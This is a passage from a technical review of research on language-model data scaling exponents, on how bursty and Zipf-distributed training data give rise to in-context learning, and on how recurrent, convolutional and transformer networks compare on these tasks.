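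Cagnetta and colleagues expect δ to be small for shallow networks, kernel methods and n-gram models, for which the task rapidly gets harder as the context gets longer. In the random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues, only the current node matters, so a longer horizon doesn't help and the whole power law in the data must come from gradual improvement at distance one.

### Measurements on two corpora

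Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, the corpus of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tokenized both with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

They measured β by counting pairs of tokens in the full training set. For TinyStories they fitted a power law to distances between 1 and 200 tokens, since most stories are no longer than that. In WikiText the correlations fall in two stages with different slopes, and they fitted only the first, up to 32 tokens.

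Counting doesn't work for γ, because this vocabulary allows 550 billion contexts of just three tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues instead trained transformers from scratch on growing portions of each corpus and recorded the loss L_n for predictions with exactly n tokens of context. L_n can't be lower than H_n. For small n, L_n levelled off as the training set grew, and they used the values it reached as estimates of H_n. They fitted γ to contexts of 1 to 16 tokens for TinyStories, but only to the first three points for WikiText, because only those had clearly levelled off. Several other architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text and not of the model.

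To measure the exponent of the learning curve directly, they trained transformers with different maximum context lengths on each amount of data and took the lowest loss for each amount. They then fitted a power law to the first points of the resulting curve. The intervals for the measured exponents are 95% confidence intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
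| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Growth of the horizon with 10 times as much data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Increase in data that halves the excess loss, as predicted | about 42 times | about 140 times |
| Measured exponent, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
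| Measured exponent, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | no data |

The agreement is good, and the formula has no adjustable constants. For TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes more data, and with 12 points its interval barely reaches the predicted range. This is consistent with the theory, under which the formula should fail once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length.

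However, the predictions are less precise than they may appear, because the errors given for them are single standard errors. A 95% range would be about twice as wide, roughly 0.16 to 0.21 for TinyStories and 0.09 to 0.19 for WikiText, so the two ranges overlap. Even within one standard error of the WikiText prediction, halving the excess loss could take anywhere from 65 to 390 times as much data.

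A second test uses the individual curves L_n, which show how the loss with n tokens of context falls as the training set grows. The curves for different n lie far apart, but according to the theory, dividing P by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make them coincide. They did for GPT-2-type transformers on both corpora, and the match became visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its error range. This agreement is less likely to be a coincidence than a single matching slope, because the same two exponents must align a whole family of curves.

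The one exception was a LLaMA-type transformer trained on TinyStories, whose curves coincided best when β was about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would give an exponent of 0.25, and halving the excess loss would take 16 times as much data instead of 42 times. But the model's actual learning curve was compatible with 0.185, the exponent for the measured β, so the two tests favour different values of β for this model. Cagnetta and colleagues leave this unexplained and regard it as a peculiarity of the architecture or of the limited range of the data.

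### How far the result reaches

The largest horizon in these experiments is only a few tens of tokens, or about a few sentences, which is enough to capture much of syntax but not the argument of an article. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theory holds at that scale. If β stayed at 0.94, ten thousand times as much text would extend a horizon of 30 tokens to about 4,000. But in WikiText the correlations change slope at around 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the exponent should change once the horizon passes that distance.

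TinyStories is a less convincing test than WikiText because transformers wrote it, using a small vocabulary and simple plots, and such text may be unusually easy for other transformers to learn. People wrote WikiText, but its γ is estimated from three points at very short distances and is used to describe the decay over the whole horizon.

I don't think the theory is fatally circular, even though the estimates of γ come from trained models. γ describes how the loss varies with context length at a fixed amount of data, and the theory predicts how the loss varies with the amount of data.

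The theory can't predict the learning curve from the raw text alone, because someone first has to train a good model on a large part of the corpus.

The published fits also omit the floor. The theory describes the excess over H_∞, but the fits for both γ and the learning curves treat the loss itself as a power law, as if H_∞ were zero. The two sides of the comparison are therefore consistent with each other, but the fitted values are not exponents of the excess loss, and fitting a floor can change an exponent a great deal. Barkeshli and colleagues did fit a floor and found a data exponent of 0.41 for web pages, more than twice the values here, though on different text. It is unknown whether the agreement would hold if both sides included a floor.

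Cagnetta and colleagues also tested the assumption that δ exceeds γ/(2β). They took the curves L_n for contexts of up to 12 tokens, kept only the part where the training set was at least ten times the threshold for that distance, and fitted how fast each curve approached its limit. All the fitted values of δ were above 0.185, which supports the assumption for one type of transformer on TinyStories at short distances. Part of the margin over 0.185 may come from the method, however, because the fits included a floor, which tends to make a curve look steeper.

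The threshold also depends on the assumption that a model can't use tokens at a distance where even the strongest pairwise correlation is lost in noise. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that convolutional networks beat this limit on hierarchical grammars, and they think another architecture or training method might do so on real language. The exponent would then be larger than γ/(2β) for the same text.

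The paper presents its theory as the first that can predict the exponent for language models trained on natural text. Simon and colleagues, writing in April 2026, cite it as recent progress but still conclude that no framework predicts exponents robustly. They add that the exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimizer as well as on the data. Their caution seems justified given the evidence, which comes from two small corpora. The formula also covers only how the loss falls with the amount of data, not with the number of parameters or the amount of computation. A more demanding test would use corpora whose predicted exponents differ widely, since the predictions for TinyStories and WikiText differ by only 0.044, and would publish the predictions before anyone trains the models.

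## Bursty data and learning from context

The learning curves so far describe in-weights learning, in which a network stores information in its weights through gradient updates. Language models can also learn from a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt defines three invented words and then asks about one of them, the model can usually answer, although the word appears nowhere in its training data.

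Researchers had long known how to produce in-context learning on purpose. They trained a network on many small tasks and reassigned the labels in each one, so the network had to learn the labels from the examples in the current task. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a transformer, only to predict the next token of text, but in 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues reported that it could learn from examples in its prompt.

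Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that natural text resembles a long series of small tasks. Common words keep roughly the same meaning everywhere, so memorising them is useful. But most words are rare, and rare words are bursty, meaning that their uses cluster together. When a page uses an unusual name five times, a model has to learn about that name mostly from the page itself, because what it read a million pages earlier is of little help.

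### Sequences of handwritten characters

Chan and colleagues tested this idea on data that they could control completely. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each by different people. Each character is a class, and its label is a number that stays the same throughout training. A training sequence consists of eight drawings, each followed by its label, and a ninth drawing, the query. A transformer with 12 layers has to predict the query's label. There are two kinds of sequence:

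- In a bursty sequence, the query's class appears three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by repeating the most common label.
- In a non-bursty sequence, all the drawings come from random classes. With 1,600 classes, the query's class is among the eight pairs only about 0.5% of the time.

A network can solve a bursty sequence by finding a similar drawing in the context and copying its label, or by remembering which label the character always has. Both methods give the same answer, so the training loss doesn't reveal which one the network uses. Chan and colleagues therefore tested the two abilities separately:

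- The test of in-context learning shows four drawings from each of two classes that were not in the training data. One class gets the label 0 and the other the label 1, at random for each sequence. The researchers compare only the network's scores for these two labels, so guessing is right half of the time.
- The test of in-weights learning uses familiar classes with their usual labels, but the query's class is missing from the context. The network has to choose among all the labels, so guessing is right about once in 1,600 times.

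### What makes a transformer learn from context

The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the transformers learned from context and the less they learned in their weights. In the remaining experiments on these two abilities, 90% of the sequences were bursty.

Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. This is only partly because each class is then rarer, since the network with 1,600 classes had memorised much less even after the same number of exposures to each class. Chan and colleagues then rotated and mirrored the drawings to get 12,800 classes, and in-context learning improved again. Some characters look the same after rotation, so part of this gain may come from identical drawings with different labels. Burstiness and a large number of classes were both necessary for in-context learning.

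Two further changes made the meaning of a drawing less fixed. The first gave each class several possible labels, with one chosen at random for each sequence and kept throughout it. With five labels per class, a network that relied only on memory would be right about a fifth of the time, whereas the context of a bursty sequence contains the right label. More labels per class led to more in-context learning.

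The second change was to how much the images within a class varied. In the easiest condition, each class was a single image. In others, the researchers added random noise to the image, and in the hardest they used all 20 drawings. To their surprise, in-context learning was stronger when the classes varied more. Variation makes it harder to find a match in the context, but it seems to have hindered memorising even more.

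The networks did only slightly better on in-context tests with classes from the training data than on tests with new classes, so they had learned a general procedure for using the context. Recurrent networks trained on the same sequences never learned to do this.

### Common and rare classes

All these networks tended towards one kind of learning at the expense of the other, but large language models do both. Chan and colleagues suspected that unequal frequencies were responsible, since a network could memorise the common classes and would need the context for the rest. They trained transformers on 12,800 classes in which the k-th most common had a probability proportional to k^(−a). The exponent a is the whole power here, so a = 1 corresponds to α = 0 in the quantization model. The following table shows how the exponent divides the data:

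| Exponent a | Most common class | Ten most common classes together | Average frequency of each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 1 in 12,800 |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 1 in 220,000 |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% | 1 in 3.4 million |

When all classes were equally frequent, the transformers learned only from context. As the exponent increased, in-context learning disappeared and the networks memorised the ten most common classes. At an exponent of 1, they did both well. At 3, they memorised even the common classes less well, because three classes made up 97% of the data. The networks did not memorise the rare classes at any exponent, where Chan and colleagues count all but the ten most common as rare.

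Chan and colleagues call the match with Zipf's law for words a coincidence and warn that the best exponent may depend on the training regime. When the networks trained at an exponent of 1 could choose any label, instead of only 0 or 1 as in the two-way test, they did worse than the networks trained on equal frequencies because they chose labels from the context less often, though they still did well above chance.

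### How a network learns to copy a label

Chan and colleagues measured what the networks could do but didn't examine their internal workings. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced the main effects in a network small enough to analyse, with two attention layers and a classifier. The items are random lists of numbers instead of drawings, and each of the 32 labels covers many classes. In the standard setting, a sequence contains eight item-label pairs and a query.

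The network learns from context by means of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. It works in four steps:

1. In the first layer, each label pays attention to the token just before it, which is the item it belongs to.
2. The first layer adds a copy of that item to the label's internal representation.
3. In the second layer, the query pays attention to the label that carries a copy of a matching item.
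4. The second layer passes this label on to the classifier, which outputs it.

The procedure never uses the identity of the item, so it works for items the network has never seen.

Reddy's simplified formula for the induction head shows why such a mechanism appears suddenly. One number sets how strongly labels attend to the preceding item, and another sets how strongly the query seeks a match. The result is the share of the query's attention that falls on the correct label, out of 17 tokens:

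| Attention to the preceding item | Search for a match | Attention on the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | 5 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 88% |

Either part alone barely reduces the loss, so gradient descent strengthens it only slowly. The loss is nearly flat around the starting point, then drops steeply.

The network leaves the flat region by first learning a simpler method. Before the drop, its accuracy rises slowly towards 1/8 because it learns to choose at random among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32. This teaches the classifier to read labels from the context, and with a better classifier, learning the attention steps reduces the loss more. To test this explanation, Reddy reduced the number of labels to eight, so that every label occurred in every context and the simpler method was no better than guessing among all the labels. Only two of six networks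 then learned to copy.

Singh and colleagues note in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) that induction heads also appear in large transformers trained on natural language, at about the same time as a sudden change in the loss. They held some of a small network's activations fixed during training and found three components that interact to form the induction head. This agrees with Reddy's explanation, in which several parts have to work before any of them is useful.

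Reddy explains the effects of the data by how fast the network memorises and how fast it learns to copy from the context. More classes and more variation slow down memorising, while more copies of the query's class in the context speed up learning to copy. Once copying works, the loss is almost zero and memorising stops. Reddy's network always ended up memorising if even some of the sequences were not bursty, whereas Chan and colleagues' transformers learned from context with 10% non-bursty sequences. Copying can't solve non-bursty sequences, so a network trained for long enough should memorise them.

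### A race between copying and memorising

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) turned the idea of a race into formulas in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Their data contain K items, each with one of two labels. A sequence has n labelled items, usually 100, and the query repeats one of them. Each item and its label form a single token, so the first two steps of the induction head are unnecessary and one attention layer is enough. Networks memorised the labels when K was well below 10,000 and copied them from the sequence when K was well above it.

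Nguyen and Reddy argue that, above the threshold, the network learns to copy before it has finished memorising. A lack of room to memorise does not seem to explain the copying, because the memorising part of the network could learn as many as 50,000 items in separate runs.

They assume that the prediction is a sum of two contributions, one from a part that memorises and the other from attention. Let c be the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and approaches 0 as the network memorises the items. Training strengthens copying at a rate proportional to c/n. The rate depends on c because there is nothing to gain from copying when the answer is already right, and on n because an untrained attention layer spreads its attention over all n items. If the network memorised nothing, copying would appear after a time of about

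2.5·n·e^(−b),

where b is the strength of matching at the start of training, which is random. If c falls to zero well before that, copying never appears.

Nguyen and Reddy found that the time a network takes to memorise K items grows as K^0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long. The threshold is the K at which memorising takes as long as learning to find the right item in the context. Finding the right item takes longer to learn when there are more candidates, in proportion to the context length n, so the threshold should grow as n^(1/0.7), or about n^1.43. The exponent measured in the full transformer was 1.41, which means that doubling the context length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7.

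The theory also accounts for several other observations:

- **Identical training can give opposite results.** The starting value b is in an exponent, so small differences matter. Among about 250 runs near the threshold, networks either learned to copy fairly early or never did, with few cases in between.
- **Unequal frequencies help copying.** If the Zipf exponent is 1 or less, rare items keep c above zero and the network has time to learn to copy. With a steeper distribution the network soon memorises most of what it sees. This fits the loss of in-context learning that Chan and colleagues found above an exponent of 1.
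- **A crude use of context has to come first.** In a random sequence one label is usually slightly more common than the other, and the query is slightly more likely to have it. Learning this weak rule pushes the network towards copying. When every sequence contained exactly 50 items with each label, far more networks failed to learn to copy. This resembles Reddy's result with eight labels.

The predicted and measured exponents agree well, which is impressive because Nguyen and Reddy measured the 0.7 separately. They acknowledge that a lack of capacity could still matter in other networks, and that real tasks don't divide so cleanly into memorising and copying.

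### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues noticed in 2022 that some networks lost in-context learning during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as in the 2022 study. All the sequences were bursty, so copying was enough to solve the task. In-context learning still peaked and then declined while the training loss kept falling, so developers who watch only the loss would not notice the decline. The researchers consider this a risk for small language models, which companies often train for much longer than usual.

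Singh and colleagues found that wider networks kept in-context learning for longer, but deeper ones did not. They also compared two datasets of 256,000 images each, and in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly with 12,800 classes of 20 images than with 1,600 classes of 160. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, and with an exponent of 2 in-context learning never appeared. It also faded when they replaced the images with groups of word representations from the LLaMA language models. They trained only two networks for each setting.

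Nguyen and Reddy attribute the fading to a common training penalty on large weights. After a network has learned to copy, memorising becomes very slow but doesn't stop. If w is the strength of the copying part and c₃ measures how much the memorising part still has to learn, the loss is approximately c₃·e^(−w) + λw²/2, where λ is the size of the penalty. This loss is lowest when w·e^w = c₃/λ, which gives w = 5.2 when c₃ is 1,000 times λ, 1.7 when c₃ is 10 times λ, and 0.6 when they are equal. As the network slowly memorises the data, c₃ falls, and the penalty shrinks the copying part until it is gone.

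This explanation only partly fits the 2023 experiments. Singh and colleagues found that the ability to learn from context faded without any penalty on the weights, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model it persists without one. A moderate penalty on all the weights prevented the fading, at least for as long as they trained. The explanation fits better with their results from penalising parts of the network separately. Penalising the layers that probably store memorised facts helped, but penalising only the attention layers didn't.

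Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied what replaces in-context learning after it fades. They trained a two-layer attention network on sequences with only two labelled drawings and a query from the same class as one of them. Once in-context learning had faded, the network was hardly better than chance when the correct label was missing from the context, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong drawing, the network was right 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used its weights to pick out which label in the context belonged to the query, a strategy the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning.

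Both strategies use nearly the same second layer, which finds a label in the context and copies it to the output, but their first layers differ. During in-context learning, each label attends to the drawing before it, as in Reddy's induction head. Later, each label attends to itself, so the second layer compares the query with the label alone. Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer at every stage of training with its final version, and after the initial flat phase the modified network behaved almost the same as the original.

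Because the two strategies share a layer, each can help the other develop. When labels are reshuffled in every sequence, only copying works, yet networks took very long to learn it. They learned it quickly when the researchers gave them the trained second layer of a network that had ended up with the other strategy. In-context learning therefore appears more easily on data that can also be solved in another way. However, a network that had fully learned the other strategy never switched to copying, even on bursty data.

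Singh and colleagues condensed these results into a small mathematical model. In the model, two mechanisms share two of their three parts, and a penalty discourages the network from keeping both. The copying mechanism is faster to learn but has a slightly higher final loss, so it appears first and then gives way to the other. If the final losses are equal, copying persists. They suspected that the extra loss came from having to match two different drawings of the same character, so they made the drawing in the context identical to the query. Copying then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in the 12-layer network from the 2023 study.

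This may be relevant to text, where a name usually recurs with the same spelling. The data that work best in these experiments vary widely between sequences but repeat items exactly within a sequence, and natural text has both properties. In 2023, Singh and colleagues knew of no documented case of fading in a large language model. They suggested that the large vocabulary and Zipf-distributed frequencies of language postpone fading.

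The two explanations differ on what happens inside the network. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying and memorising are separate parts that compete only because each reduces the loss left for the other to reduce, whereas in the 2025 experiments they share components. Nguyen and Reddy's network also has a separate part that can memorise, while the network in the 2025 experiments has only attention layers. The same data could well lead to fading for different reasons in different networks.

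### A test on videos

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*, tested the properties on Ego4D, a large collection of videos of everyday activities filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. The dataset includes written descriptions of the actions and labels for the verb and noun in each description. They connected a pretrained vision network to a pretrained language model, kept both fixed, and trained only the 188 million parameters that connect them. Each training example has 16 videos with descriptions, followed by a query video for the model to describe.

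In the bursty version, half of the videos in the context share the query's verb and half share its noun, but none share both. If the query shows someone cutting a carrot, the context might include cutting paper and washing a carrot. Yu and colleagues then removed one property at a time from the training data and measured whether the descriptions improved as the model received more examples:

| Change to the training data | Effect on learning from examples |
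|---|---|
| Random videos in the context instead of related ones | Descriptions improved with up to four examples, then levelled off or got worse |
| Only the 100 most common actions | Much less benefit from examples |
| Only the 500 most common actions | Slightly less benefit, but better descriptions without any examples |
| One standard verb and noun for each action | Somewhat less benefit, mostly in meaning and not in wording |

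With 500 actions, the models did better from memory and worse from context, which resembles the trade-off that Chan and colleagues found. With all the properties present, the models also benefited from examples of actions that weren't in their training data, including actions from a different collection of kitchen videos, while two larger models trained on general web data did not.

These results support the earlier findings, but Yu and colleagues assembled the contexts themselves, so they did not measure how clustered actions are in real recordings. Their test contexts always contained related videos, which favours models that had seen such contexts in training. Restricting the data to 100 or 500 actions changed the number of actions as well as the shape of their distribution, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skew from that of diversity. The language model had also been trained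 on ordinary text beforehand and may already have been able to learn from context, in which case the new training only had to make that ability work with video.

### What these experiments leave open

Most of these experiments use a simple kind of in-context learning, in which the network finds a matching item and copies its label. Copying isn't enough for many prompts. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo and ends with Peru, an induction head can't answer, because Lima doesn't occur in the prompt. The model has to recognise the relation and retrieve the answer from its weights. Context-constrained in-weights learning also uses both the context and the weights, but it chooses among labels already in the prompt.

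Chan and colleagues also define burstiness narrowly. A sequence is either bursty, with exactly three examples of the query's class, or not bursty. In a text, words recur at all distances, some after a sentence and others after a chapter. Varying the share of bursty sequences doesn't show which distances matter or how strong the clustering must be. Their transformers predicted only the last label of each sequence, whereas a language model predicts every token, including the repeated names. They list experiments with symbols and next-token prediction as future work.

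In a different account, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues showed in 2021 that in-context learning can be framed as Bayesian inference, in which the model infers from the prompt which of many possible tasks produced it. Suppose that a model knows 1,000 equally likely tasks, and that each example in the prompt has a one in ten chance of being compatible with any given wrong task. The probability of the right task is about 9% after two examples, 50% after three and 91% after four. The model improves with each example without any change to its weights.

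This account also predicts that words cluster. Suppose a rare word occurs in one document out of 1,000 and makes up 1% of the tokens there. Its overall frequency is one in 100,000, but once it has occurred in a document, each later token is 1,000 times more likely to be that word. On this account, words are bursty because each document has its own hidden topic, so an experiment that only makes the data more bursty can't show whether the networks respond to the repetition or to the topic.

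Chan and colleagues regard their results as evidence that models don't only draw on examples from training, since their transformers handled new characters with random labels. An inference account can accommodate this if the possible tasks include a general rule of copying the matching item's label, but it must then explain how the network learned that rule. The accounts also use different measures of in-context learning. Singh and colleagues noted in 2023 that Xie and colleagues define it by the model's loss, not by its accuracy on new items. Loss can fall over the course of a prompt because the model recognises a familiar topic, even if the model can't learn a new label.

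## The same data given to different network architectures

An induction head is built from attention layers, so a network without attention might not become able to learn from context when trained on bursty data. Chan and colleagues tested this by training recurrent networks, whose internal state has a fixed size, on their sequences of handwritten characters.

### Recurrent networks on bursty data

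Chan and colleagues tried plain recurrent networks and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), whose learned gates control what the internal state keeps and discards. As with the transformers, 90% of the training sequences were bursty, and the image encoder, hidden-layer size and loss function were the same. Good training settings differ between architectures, so they made 15 runs for each architecture with 2 layers and another 15 with 12 layers. They chose the maximum learning rate at random for each run, between 0.00001 and 0.1, and the length of the warm-up, between 1 and 10,000 steps. The learning rate scales the parameter changes at every step, and it rises to its maximum during the warm-up.

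Some of the transformers learned from context, but the recurrent networks never did better than guessing in any of their 60 runs. The transformers also recalled the trained labels as well as the recurrent networks did, or slightly better. The networks were only roughly matched in size. The 12-layer LSTM had about 628,000 parameters and the 12-layer transformer 831,000, though the two-layer versions were within about 10% of each other. Chan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning depends on both the data and the architecture.

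Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the experiment with 13 architectures. Three were recurrent: the plain network, the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Two were convolutional, and two were transformers built like GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. The other six, such as Mamba, were newer designs that try to combine the cheap step-by-step processing of recurrent networks with the parallel training of transformers. Lee and colleagues varied the share of bursty sequences and averaged the results over many training runs:

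| Share of bursty sequences | Architectures that learned from context on average |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 50% | LLaMA-type transformer, Hyena |
| 90% | The same two, and the GPT-2-type transformer, Mamba, H3 and RWKV |
| 100% | The same six, while the recurrent and convolutional networks, S4 and RetNet still mostly memorised |

All the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, so these differences were not visible in the training loss. Even the two transformers behaved differently. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is because the two models represent positions differently. The GPT-2 type learns a separate embedding for each position, while the LLaMA type uses rotary encoding, which also reflects the distance between tokens.

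All three recurrent networks learned from context in at least one run when 90% or 100% of the sequences were bursty, and the GRU did so even at 50%. This contradicts Chan and colleagues' result, but Lee and colleagues attribute it to luck in their search over training settings, because recurrent networks failed on average. The only architecture that never succeeded was a convolutional network whose filters give each position in the context a fixed weight regardless of its content.

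The two searches differed in ways that could explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues used three learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001. Chan and colleagues drew theirs from a range spanning four powers of ten, so only about 15 of their 60 recurrent runs would have fallen in this interval. If one recurrent run in ten succeeded at such learning rates, there would be about a one-in-five chance that all 15 failed. Lee and colleagues also tried wider recurrent networks in some runs, with up to 224 units per layer instead of 64, which leaves more room in the internal state for eight drawings and their labels. Training time is a less likely explanation, because the recurrent networks that succeeded did so after roughly 30,000 steps and Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000.

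Attention is therefore not necessary for bursty data to produce in-context learning, but it makes this far more likely. RetNet, one of the newer designs, learned from context in only 2 of 108 runs. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues had already found in 2021 that LSTMs could learn in context on synthetic text from hidden Markov models, which generate each token from a hidden state that changes at random, so the failure in 2022 was specific to a task that memorising could also solve.

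### Tasks that only the context can solve

Lee and colleagues also trained the 13 architectures on tasks in which every prompt poses a new problem, so memorising can't help. In associative recall, a prompt lists pairs of symbols, matched afresh at random for every prompt, and ends with a symbol whose partner the network has to name. All the architectures learned this task when there were few symbols. With 40 symbols, the differences between them were large. The networks saw at most 31 examples per prompt in training, and the last column of the table shows what happened when the prompts were far longer than that:

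| Architecture | 40 symbols, 31 examples, best run | 40 symbols, 31 examples, average run | 20 symbols, 1,023 examples, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 40% | 11% | 98% |
| LSTM | 74% | 16% | 99% |
| GRU | 71% | 24% | 51% |
| Mamba | 80% | 80% | 27% |
| GPT-2-type transformer | 80% | 79% | 9% |
| LLaMA-type transformer | 80% | 80% | 5% |

The best possible accuracy in the first two columns is about 80%, because the 40 symbols form 20 pairs and 31 random examples include any given pair only about 80% of the time. The best LSTM came close to this limit, but the average LSTM was far below it. Even when the answer could come only from the context, recurrent networks were much harder to train than transformers.

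On a second task, linear regression, even the best recurrent networks had much higher error than the transformer. Each prompt contains examples of a new linear function, and the network has to predict the function's value at a new point. With 20-dimensional inputs, always guessing zero gives a mean squared error of 20. After 31 examples, the best plain recurrent network had an error of 8.1, the best LSTM 4.4, and the LLaMA-type transformer 0.01.

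On the very long prompts, the ranking was almost reversed. The LSTM still recalled nearly every pair, while both transformers fell to 9% or less. Lee and colleagues expected this for the GPT-2-style transformer, which has no trained code for positions it has never seen, but not for the LLaMA-style one. When they trained transformers without a position code, the best runs kept nearly perfect accuracy on long prompts. Much of the failure therefore came from the position encoding rather than from attention itself.

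Lee and colleagues then trained the same architectures, with about 33 million parameters each, on 5.12 billion tokens of TinyStories. The LSTM and one of the convolutional networks reached a similar loss but differed considerably in how much their predictions improved with a longer context. Most of the architectures abruptly became better at using context, as transformers do when induction heads form. Most of them have no attention heads, and Lee and colleagues leave open what mechanism produces the improvement in those networks.

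### Why convolutional networks need fewer examples on trees

The random hierarchy model makes it possible to predict in advance how architectures will differ, which no theory did for the experiments on in-context learning. In their 2025 work on these grammars, Cagnetta and colleagues trained both convolutional networks and transformers to predict the last token of a sequence.

A learner needs about v·m^r/(1−f) examples to detect a correlation across r rules of the tree, where v is the number of symbols per level, m the number of rules per symbol and f the fraction of permitted strings. For a transformer at level ℓ, r is 2ℓ+1, which counts the rule of the common ancestor and ℓ rules on each side.

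A convolutional network can shorten this path because its filters are the same at every position, and so are the rules of the grammar:

1. The network first learns to group synonyms in the string next to the last token's own. Here the path has three rules, so this takes v·m³/(1−f) examples, as many as for a transformer.
2. The same filter now translates every other string in the sequence into its latent symbol. This includes strings whose own correlation with the last token is still too weak to detect.
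3. To reach the second level, the network correlates the last token with strings of these latent symbols and no longer with strings of tokens. The symbols are one level higher in the tree, so the path has four rules instead of five.
4. Each new level gives the next filter its input in the same way. The path down to the string always has one rule, while the path down to the last token has ℓ.

With the rule of the common ancestor, the total is ℓ+2, and the number of examples needed to reach level ℓ is

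P = v·m^(ℓ+2)/(1−f).

For v = 16, m = 4 and strings of two symbols, f is 1/4 and the thresholds are:

| Latent level | Convolutional network | Transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,365 | 1,365 | 1 |
| 2 | 5,461 | 21,845 | 4 |
| 3 | 21,845 | 349,525 | 16 |

Each level multiplies the excess loss by f for both architectures, but the convolutional network needs only m times as many examples, while the transformer needs m² times as many. The convolutional network's scaling exponent is therefore log(1/f)/log m, twice the transformer's. In this grammar the exponents are 1 and 1/2, so reducing the excess loss to a hundredth of its value takes 100 times as many examples for the convolutional network and 10,000 times as many for the transformer.

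Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks that had one layer for each of the tree's four levels and filters that covered two symbols at a time without overlapping. The loss passed through the same four stages as the transformer's, but much faster. The slope agreed with the formula for several combinations of v and m. The convolutional networks' internal representations also developed in the same way as the transformers'.

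On these grammars, the data determine the heights of the steps in the learning curve, because each height is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve with a given stretch of context. The position of each step depends on both the data and the network.

### Separating the effect of shared weights

The two networks differed in more than weight sharing, so Cagnetta and colleagues ran two controls. The first tested the effect of the optimizer, because they had trained the convolutional networks with plain gradient descent and the transformers with Adam. Switching a transformer to plain gradient descent did not change the slope of its learning curve, so the optimizer could not account for the difference in exponents.

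The second control was a locally connected network, which has the same small filters as a convolutional network but separate weights at every position, so it has to learn to recognise the same string separately at each one. The theory therefore predicts that it will match the convolutional network only up to the first latent level, where the two thresholds are equal.

The loss curves for v = 24 and m = 6 followed this prediction. The first two steps, which correspond to using the sibling token and the first latent level, came at about the same time for both networks. The third came noticeably later for the locally connected network, and the fourth was delayed even more. By the formulas, a learner that can't reuse what it has found needs 6 times as many examples for the third step and 36 times as many for the fourth. Rescaling the number of training steps by a constant made the later part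 of the curve coincide with the transformer's. Locality alone may change how soon learning starts, but the larger exponent comes from weight sharing.

Transformers also apply the same matrices at every position, so it isn't obvious why they can't reuse a discovery too. One likely reason is that attention first has to learn which tokens belong together, and a transformer with learned position codes may have to learn this separately at each position. The training objective also seems to matter. In the experiments of Korchinski and colleagues, transformers that predicted tokens masked at random positions needed a number of examples proportional to m⁵ on a tree of depth 4. For the third latent level, the convolutional formula also gives m⁵, while the transformer formula gives m⁷. They measured when a classifier could read off the root, which is not the quantity in the formulas, but the result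 suggests that a transformer can reuse its knowledge if training requires predictions everywhere in the sequence.

In the earlier calculation for classification, sharing weights did not reduce the number of examples needed, because that number is set by the hardest strings to learn, which are at the lowest level. Weight sharing can therefore change the exponent on one task but not on another that uses the same grammar.

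The convolutional networks also had an advantage because their filters matched the boundaries of the strings exactly. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that their result seems to contradict the common view that transformers are better suited to sequences, and attribute the result to the strict hierarchy of the data. They propose repeating the comparison on trees of varying shape and on grammars with dependencies between distant branches, where attention's flexibility might help. Until someone does this, the doubled exponent is a result about regular trees and provides little evidence about text.

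### When two rules fit the same data

In a random hierarchy model, a learner that ignores the tree pays for it with a higher loss. Other datasets fit a hierarchical rule and a simpler one equally well, so the data can't decide between them. A classic example is how English forms questions. "The dog is barking" becomes "Is the dog barking?", which fits two rules:

- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front.
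- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front.

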